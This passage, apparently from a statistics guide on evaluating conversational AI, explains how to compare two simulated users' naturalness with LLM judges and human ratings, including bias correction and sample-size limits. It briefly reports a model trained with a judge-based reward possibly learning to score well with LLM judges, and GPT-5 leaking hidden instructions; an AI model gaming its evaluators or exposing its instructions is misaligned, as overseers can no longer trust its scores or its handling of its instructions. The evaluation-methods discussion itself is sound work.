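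In Samanta and colleagues' group chats, the judges also agreed with each other far more than with people. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, though, part of this gap arises because the human raters disagreed with each other. When they compared each rater with the average of the others on the four dialogue sets, kappa was only 0.29 to 0.52, so the judges matched the human labels about as well as a typical rater did.

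The judges also tended to give lower ratings than people. This severity is a shared error on every item it affects, but it cancels out when ratings are subtracted to get a gap. A correlation between errors on single items can therefore overstate how much two judges' errors overlap in a naturalness gap. The hotel team would learn more from the errors in the gap itself, which it can calculate only with human ratings of both guests.

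### What each outcome supports

The table assumes that both judges scored the same conversations and that the team has already checked for pipeline errors.

| Outcome | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges find a gap in the same direction | The direction does not depend on which of these two judges the team uses. The judges may still share a preference or have seen a lucky batch. | Score new scenarios, then collect human ratings on a sample. |
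| Only one judge finds a gap | Nothing yet, because one result can be significant and the other not through noise alone. | Test the difference between the gaps. If it exceeds noise, compare the score distributions and edit single features. |
| The judges find clear gaps in opposite directions | The team can't claim that either system is more natural. At least one judge departs from any single human reference. | Compare ratings of named components, check for family preference, and collect human ratings. |
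| Neither judge finds a gap | Equality only if both confidence intervals lie within the limits set in advance. Both judges may also miss the same difference. | Look for scores crowded at one end of the scale, then try pairwise comparison. |

Three of these outcomes occur in one experiment in *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). The system lets managers practise difficult conversations with a simulated employee. One version used Nova Sonic 2, an Amazon model that takes in and produces speech directly. The other combined speech recognition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and speech synthesis. Both versions ran the same 148 scenarios, and four judges rated the employee on nine dimensions on a 5-point scale. Wu and colleagues published each gap between the versions only as marginal (under 0.5 points), moderate or substantial (over 1.5 points).

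The Claude version led substantially on authenticity, the dimension closest to naturalness, under all four judges. It also led substantially on language pattern under three judges, but the gap was marginal under Nova Pro. Those gaps differ by more than a full point, so with 148 scenarios, noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

Nova Pro belongs to the same family as the losing system, so family preference is an obvious possible explanation for its disagreement with the other judges. But Nova Pro gave the Claude version a substantial lead on authenticity, so any such preference would have to affect some dimensions much more than others. Nova Pro may instead have interpreted "language pattern" differently. Researchers in this position could base their claim on the other two judges, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5, which are unrelated to either system and found a substantial lead on both dimensions.

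All four judges found a marginal gap on the employee's initial reaction. This does not show that the two versions were equally good, because "marginal" could mean a gap of 0.4, twice the smallest gap that matters to the hotel team.

MirrorBench is closer to the case of opposite directions, since some judges preferred the imitations to real users and at least one leaned toward the real users. A third LLM judge would not have settled that disagreement. If it had agreed with GPT-5, the two-to-one majority might only have meant that the new judge shared GPT-5's preferences. The same applies to the contrasts in CoMPASS where the judges differed on direction.

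### Order, direction and size

Changing the judge can erase or reverse the gap between two systems even if the overall order of the group barely changes. It can also change the size of a gap but not its direction. Reports of "robust" rankings often don't distinguish between stability in the overall order, in the direction of a gap, and in its size.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AnthroDial*, had two LLM judges and human annotators score private-message chats by six models, with 50 chats per model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines yes-or-no checks, such as whether the wording is colloquial and whether the speaker asks again about something already answered. It covers human-likeness more broadly than naturalness. All three sources put Claude 4.6 Thinking first or joint first, GPT-5.5 fifth and the small Qwen3.5-9B last. The table shows the gaps between three pairs of models, calculated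 from the published averages:

| Gap | Human annotators | Qwen3.5-397B judge | DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 minus Qwen3.5-9B | +0.264 | +0.241 | +0.175 |
| Claude 4.6 Thinking minus Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.044 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-397B minus DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.007 | −0.027 | −0.014 |

Changing the judge affects the gap in each row differently. GPT-5.5 stays ahead of the small Qwen model throughout, though its lead is a third smaller with the DeepSeek judge than with people. Claude's lead over Gemini almost disappears with either judge. Both judges give these two models average scores of about 0.98, so a ceiling effect may be hiding the difference.

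In the last row, the two judges agree with each other but disagree with the human raters. The human gap of 0.007 is probably noise with only 50 chats per model, and the paper gives no standard errors. Even so, a team that relied on cross-judge replication would have reported a small lead for DeepSeek that the human ratings do not support. Family preference is an unlikely cause, because the judges are the two models being compared and the Qwen judge gave DeepSeek the larger lead.

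Liu and colleagues report that Kendall's tau was at least 0.80 for every pair of raters. They also report that the two LLM judges produced identical rankings, but each judge has a tie in a different place. The judges never rank two models in opposite orders. This is good evidence that the broad order stays the same when the judge changes but, as in CoMPASS, it provides little evidence about the order of two neighbouring models.

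Changing the judge can also affect the results for one quality while the overall ranking stays the same. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 score the same replies from 1 to 10. The overall order of the five was the same under both judges.

One of the chatbots, Emotional-llama, is a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training for empathy. According to the GPT-4o judge, it had gained empathy and lost some ability to give ethical guidance. Here are its scores per reply, minus those of the original Llama 3:

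| | GPT-4o judge | Gemini 2.5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Ethical guidance | −0.20 | −0.52 |

With Gemini as the judge, the gain in empathy almost disappears and the loss in ethical guidance more than doubles. When the judges scored whole dialogues, the empathy gap changed from +0.42 to −0.07. Deng and colleagues conclude that the comparative rankings are stable, which is true of the overall averages but not of this trade-off. They don't give standard errors, so the change in the empathy gap would need a paired test.

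The kind of stability the team needs depends on its claim. To shortlist the best three of ten simulators, it needs the order to be stable near the cut-off. To say that guest A sounds more natural than guest B, it needs the direction of that one gap to be stable. If it will pay more for guest A only when the lead is at least 0.2 points, it also needs the size of the gap to be stable.

Kim and colleagues come closest to preserving all three. They had Sonnet 5 re-judge every conversation that Opus 5 had judged, giving 36 average scores for different combinations of models and tasks. The two judges' averages differed by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both judges always ranked the models in the same order. Most of the questions were also unusually concrete, such as whether one speaker had asked for a secret. When the judges disagreed, Sonnet tended to count implied requests and hedged agreements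 that Opus rejected.

This is encouraging for questions of that kind, but both judges are Claude models. Kim and colleagues also note that their scores do not measure how naturally the models converse. A naturalness question leaves much more room for interpretation, so the hotel team can't assume its own gap would be as stable.

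## Using human ratings to settle the question

If two LLM judges disagree about how much more natural guest A is than guest B, human ratings can show how large a gap a specific group of people perceives. Another group may perceive a different gap, so the hotel team has to decide whose perception it cares about before recruiting raters.

### Recruiting raters and showing them the conversations

The raters could be travellers who have used booking chats, or hotel staff who answer them and have read thousands of real guests' messages. The choice can greatly affect the size of the gap they perceive. In Onda and colleagues' speech experiment, English listeners perceived a larger accent gap than Japanese listeners given the same instruction.

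The choice of raters can also change how good an LLM judge looks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated more strongly with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. This may be because non-experts and models both rely on surface features, though Bavaresco and colleagues call this speculative. The models are several generations old, so the size of the difference is probably out of date.

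A few raters can't represent a large group, however many conversations they read. Suppose people differ in how much they like guest A's style, so that their personal gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This alone gives the average gap a standard error of 0.3 / √6 = 0.12 with six raters, or 0.04 with 60.

Once there are enough raters, adding scenarios usually helps more than repeating ratings, as it does with LLM judges. Suppose the perceived gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.8, and single ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then 600 ratings give these standard errors:

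one rating for each of 600 scenarios: √((0.8² + 0.6²) / 600) = 0.041

six ratings for each of 100 scenarios: √((0.8² + 0.6² / 6) / 100) = 0.084

The team still needs several ratings of some conversations to measure how much people disagree. With single votes, like those in Han and Kim's data, it can't tell whether the judge is wrong or the voter is unusual. It could collect six ratings for each of 50 randomly chosen scenarios and one for each of the rest.

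*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that the hotel team could largely copy. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to write a particular person's next message, then recruited 360 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Each participant read some of a user's earlier messages, saw one real and one generated reply in random order, and chose the one they thought the user had written. The researchers collected six judgments per pair and excluded participants who got fewer than 75% of the comprehension questions right. The study cost about $2,880, or 80 cents per judgment.

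Different participants saw different models' replies, so a difference between two models could partly come from the participants. The hotel team can avoid this by showing each rater both guests in the same scenario. The order should be random, and the raters shouldn't see the systems' names or the LLM judges' scores. The raters should also get the same question and material as the judges. If the judges read transcripts, for example, the raters shouldn't hear recordings.

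### Why the disputed conversations are not enough

It is tempting to save money by collecting human ratings only where the LLM judges disagree. Suppose two judges choose between the guests in 1,000 scenarios, with no ties, and pick different guests in 200 of them. People would choose A in 60% of the scenarios where the judges agree and in 40% of those where they split. A's human win rate over all the scenarios is then:

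0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

A team that collected ratings only for the splits would get 40% and conclude that B was ahead. If it collected ratings for 100 scenarios of each kind and took a simple average, it would get 50%, which is also wrong. Weighting each kind by its share of all scenarios, as in the formula, gives the correct 56%.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 scenarios chosen entirely at random. But the team gets 100 ratings of disputed scenarios instead of about 40, which can justify the larger error if it also wants to know why the judges disagree.

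Having people rate the disputed scenarios is an efficient way to find out which judge agrees with people more often. On each disputed scenario, exactly one judge matches the human choice, while on the rest either both match it or neither does. If people side with judge 1 on 60% of the disputed scenarios, which make up 20% of the total, judge 1's overall agreement with people is 0.2 × (60% − 40%) = 4 percentage points higher than judge 2's. But both judges could still be wrong about many of the 800 scenarios on which they agree, so estimating the naturalness gap also requires human ratings of the random sample.

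### How well judges have matched people

The strongest agreement between judge and human ratings comes from systems that differ a lot. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) collected human ratings of 30 dialogues from each of 12 coding agents. Its judge, Gemma 4 31B, mentioned earlier, had a weighted kappa of 0.70 for naturalness and matched the human order on all 42 clearly separated pairs.

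Their three-point scale measured how easy an agent was to understand and talk to, which is only part of sounding human. Some agents also had faults so obvious that a judge could rank them low without detecting subtle differences. GPT-5 often repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user, and agents based on the model Devstral gave the user no reply in 23% to 34% of dialogues.

Twelve agents make 66 pairs, so 24 pairs did not differ significantly in the human ratings. These close pairs are the most like a disputed naturalness gap. King and Flanigan describe the judge's naturalness ranking as identical to the human one, which would include the order of these pairs. But with 30 dialogues per agent, the human order of close pairs is itself uncertain. King and Flanigan also don't report how well the human raters agreed with one another.

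*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges' accuracy depended heavily on which pairs they compared. The study used recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated how successful their own conversation was. The best judge reached 94% accuracy in telling the 91 most successful conversations from the 35 least successful, but none reached 70% on more ordinary pairs. Always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time on the extreme pairs and 61% on the ordinary ones.

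The same study measured how human the agents sounded in 200 phone-style conversations about flight bookings. Callers carried out each of 40 tasks with four AI systems and one human agent, and raters compared the agents in pairs. Individual raters agreed with the others 86.7% of the time. The LLM judges matched the raters' majority choice in only 37.9% to 67.2% of the 299 pairs without a tie. Always choosing the shorter conversation matched it in 60.4% of them. The judges were open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, and some of them read only transcripts, so stronger models that listen to the audio might do much better.

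Hathidara and colleagues compared MirrorBench's Claude Sonnet 4 judge of simulated users with human raters who did not know which conversations were real. They tested four combinations of imitator and dataset, with 50 to 100 conversations in each. The rank correlation between judge and human scores was 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity to the real user and 0.53 to 0.67 for the pairwise choice. For at least one sample, they chose conversations to cover a range of judge scores, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be in a random sample.

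These results can't settle the MirrorBench split. The judges disagreed about GPT-4o's imitations on ChatbotArena, but people annotated Gemini's imitations for that dataset. Hathidara and colleagues also compared only the Claude judge with people, so GPT-5 might match people better or worse. Even a high correlation would only show that the judge and people rank conversations similarly. The judges disagree about whether the average win rate is above or below one half, so researchers need people's win rate on the same 195 pairs to settle the question.

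LLM judges may agree with human ratings less on style than on content. Gandhi and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 replies from everyday dialogues with human annotations. The correlation was 0.35 for style, even after extensive work on the prompt, and above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and for completeness. With 50 replies, the 95% interval around 0.35 runs from about 0.08 to 0.57, so the true difference may be smaller.

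Gandhi and colleagues then dropped style and trained their models on the two qualities that the judge rated more reliably. These are the models that won no comparisons with real people's lines. Dropping style was reasonable given the correlations, but it shows the danger of keeping only the qualities on which a judge agrees with people, because those qualities may have little to do with naturalness.

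### When the true author is known

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one of the two replies really did come from the user, so they could score both people and the LLM judge for accuracy. They tested three versions of their model. One had only learned from examples of real replies. The other two had extra training with rewards from an LLM judge, either for matching the content of the real reply or for passing as the real user (the "Turing reward"). The table shows how often participants chose the generated reply over the real one:

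| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the evaluation, rated the Turing-reward version the most human-like on both datasets. Human raters agreed on the chatbot conversations, where that version's win rate was 7 percentage points higher than either other version's. On Reddit, they saw no clear difference between the Turing-reward and content-reward versions. The Turing-reward version's win rate was 1.8 points lower (p = 0.61), with a 95% interval from 8 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

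Participants may have missed a real difference on Reddit. They had more to read there (about 1,700 words per question instead of 1,300) and took longer to answer. Wang and colleagues advise against treating the Reddit results as conclusive. But the LLM judge, Sonnet, could also have overstated the difference. The Turing reward came from another LLM judge with much the same task, so training may have taught the model to score well with LLM judges of this kind.

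Wang and colleagues also compared how often people and Sonnet identified the real reply, using 50 users per dataset and the majority vote of about six people. Sonnet did as well as people or better in most conditions. The task was very hard for people, and the win rates in the table imply that participants picked the real reply only about half the time on average. Sonnet also had help that participants did not, because its prompt included a long scoring guide and an automatically generated list of phrases copied from the user's earlier messages or the current conversation.

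Whether Sonnet's greater accuracy makes it the better judge depends on what the team means by naturalness. If the team wants to know how natural the messages seem to people, the human ratings answer the question, because people can't tell the messages apart. A judge that detects machine text from clues people miss would show a gap that people don't perceive. If the team instead needs simulated guests that match real ones in every detectable way, perhaps because the chatbot under test might react to subtle differences, the true author of each message is a more useful standard than human opinion.

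In the table, participants chose the imitation over the real user's reply 57% of the time (interval 52% to 62%), significantly more than half. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also preferred imitations to real users in MirrorBench, so that preference alone doesn't show that they departed from human perception. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and LLMs can agree because they have similar biases. A shared bias is part of what the team is measuring if its claim is about perceived naturalness, but if the claim is about resemblance to real users, the bias is an error that human ratings can't reveal.

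### When people disagree with one another

People often disagree about naturalness and related qualities, as they did in Samanta and colleagues' group chats. Careless raters and vague questions explain some of this, and the team can reduce both. But some people find a clipped message normal where others find it odd, and training raters should not remove that difference.

The average gap still has a clear meaning when people disagree. If 60% of travellers find A more natural and 40% find B more natural, A's win rate among travellers is 60%, and neither group is wrong. But an average near zero can mean either that people notice no difference or that two groups have opposite preferences, so the team should report how many raters favoured each guest as well as the average.

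Guerdan and colleagues examine what happens when a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 30% of people think a message is natural, 30% think it is unnatural, and 40% think either answer would be fair. If forced to choose, the last group might say "natural" 80% of the time, which makes the total 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. An LLM judge with the same split might say "natural" only 20% of the time when either answer is fair, which makes its total 38%. The 24-point gap would look like a disagreement about the message, but it comes entirely from how people and the judge choose in borderline cases.

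Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it collects the same information. In the example, both people and the judge would then accept "natural" 70% of the time.

This can change which judge a team should use. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial LLMs rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge ranked best by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. Naturalness differs from toxicity, but naturalness ratings are also likely to include many borderline cases.

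When people disagree with each other, it is also unreasonable to expect an LLM judge to agree with them perfectly. Bavaresco and colleagues' data include human ratings of how plausible the last response was in telephone dialogues. GPT-4o's correlation with the combined human ratings was 0.66, compared with the 0.80 that a single human rater would achieve.

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, formalizes this comparison. It leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the LLM's ratings or that rater's are closer to those of the remaining raters. The LLM passes if it matches or beats at least half of the raters, with a small allowance in its favor because human ratings cost more.

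A judge that passes can stand in for a typical rater, but it may still give the wrong gap. Suppose every rater has a slight personal preference for one guest. The average preference of 60 raters comes close to that of the population. A single LLM judge's preference affects every conversation it rates, so adding conversations won't remove it. To measure the gap, the team needs to estimate the resulting error directly.

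### Correcting each judge's gap

The human gap on all scenarios can be split into two parts:

human gap = judge's gap + average of (human gap − judge's gap)

The team knows the judge's gap on every scenario. It doesn't know the second part, because that would take human ratings of every scenario, but it can estimate it from a random subset:

corrected gap = judge's gap on all scenarios + average of (human gap − judge's gap) on the subset

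Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The judge's scores provide a large but possibly biased sample, and the human ratings measure the bias.

Suppose the hotel team has 1,000 scenarios, all scored by both judges, and collects human ratings for a random 100:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's gap on all 1,000 scenarios | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Human gap on the 100 scenarios | 0.10 | 0.10 |
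| Judge's gap on the same 100 scenarios | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Correction (human minus judge) | −0.22 | +0.04 |
| Corrected gap | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The judges' original gaps differed by 0.25 points, but the corrected gaps differ by only 0.01. To find their standard error, let N be the number of scenarios and n the number with human ratings. If the human gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the human-minus-judge differences one of 0.85 for each judge, then:

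standard error = √(1.0² / N + 0.85² × (1/n − 1/N)) = 0.09

The 95% intervals run from about −0.09 to 0.25 for judge 1 and from −0.08 to 0.26 for judge 2. Both include zero, so the team can't say that people find guest A more natural, and both include 0.2, so the team also can't say the gap is too small to matter. If the corrected gap stayed at 0.08, about 210 scenarios with human ratings would be enough to rule out a gap of 0.2.

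The ratings still provide good evidence that judge 1 exaggerates guest A's lead, because its correction of −0.22 is 2.6 standard errors from zero. Judge 2's correction is only half a standard error from zero, so its gap is consistent with the human one.

The corrected gaps are close because both estimate the same quantity. On average over random subsets, the correction adds the human gap and subtracts the judge's gap, so the judge's bias cancels whatever its size or cause, including family preference, a bias toward long messages or unusual use of the scale. The corrected gaps still differ by 0.01 because, by chance, judge 1's gap was 0.02 higher on the subset than overall and judge 2's was 0.01 higher.

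The two corrected gaps don't independently confirm each other, since they use the same human ratings. If those 100 scenarios or their raters were unusual, both results would be wrong in the same way. But a large difference between the corrected gaps could mean that the subset was not random or that the code had matched human ratings to the wrong conversations. If the team deliberately included more disputed scenarios, it has to weight the subset as described above before computing the correction.

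The corrected gap is also only as accurate as the human ratings behind it. Guerdan and colleagues warn that forced-choice questions can distort those ratings, and prediction-powered inference would carry the distortion into the corrected gap.

For yes-or-no ratings, another approach is to model the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these into its estimate of a system's quality. In the simplest version of the idea, the judge's yes rate depends on how often it accepts conversations that people call natural (the true positive rate) and how often it accepts the rest (the false positive rate):

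share that people call natural = (judge's yes rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a judge accepts 70% of A's conversations and 60% of B's, and has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 35% for both, the formula gives 70% for A and 50% for B. The human gap is then 20 percentage points, compared with the judge's 10. But if the judge is more lenient towards A, with a false positive rate of 50% for its conversations, A's share is only 57% and the gap shrinks to 7 points. So the team has to estimate the error rates separately for each system, which takes more human ratings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* similarly allows a judge's reliability to vary between groups of outputs.

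Putting judges on a common scale does not correct the gap in this way. Züfle and colleagues rescaled several judges' scores using 32 conversations that people had scored. For the ratings of how human an agent sounded, the average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 3.08 to 0.30. But this kind of rescaling can't reverse a judge's preference, so two judges can have almost identical averages and spreads and still disagree about which system is ahead.

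### How many human ratings a judge can save

With the 100 human ratings alone, the hotel team's estimate would have been 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. Adding 1,000 scores from an LLM judge reduced the standard error only to 0.09, because the judge's gaps have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the human gaps across scenarios. If the correlation were below 0.44, the corrected estimate would be noisier than the estimate from the human ratings alone.

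The team can avoid that risk by giving the judge a weight:

corrected gap = human gap on the subset + weight × (judge's gap on all scenarios − judge's gap on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the correlation times the standard deviation of the human gaps, divided by that of the judge's gaps. In the example, this weight is about 0.68 and lowers the standard error from 0.087 to 0.082.

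Even with the best weight and an unlimited number of judge scores, the benefit has a ceiling:

effective number of human ratings = actual number / (1 − correlation²)

| Correlation between the judge's and human gaps | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a related limit for tasks with correct answers. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge correctly marks 90% of those answers. The judge's mistakes are as common as the wrong answers it has to find. Its verdicts can correlate with the truth at 0.67 at most, so combining them with 100 true labels gives no more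 precision than 180 true labels alone.

Naturalness has no correct answers, so the proof doesn't directly apply, but the correlations reported so far lead to a similar conclusion. MirrorBench's correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 would make 100 human ratings worth about 140 to 195. For style in Gandhi and colleagues' data, 100 ratings would be worth 114. These are rough estimates, partly because some of the correlations are rank correlations and the formula uses ordinary ones.

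These correlations may also be too optimistic, because they are between scores, not gaps. In Landesberg's data, the correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27. At that level, even unlimited judge scores would be worth only eight more human ratings for every hundred the team had collected.
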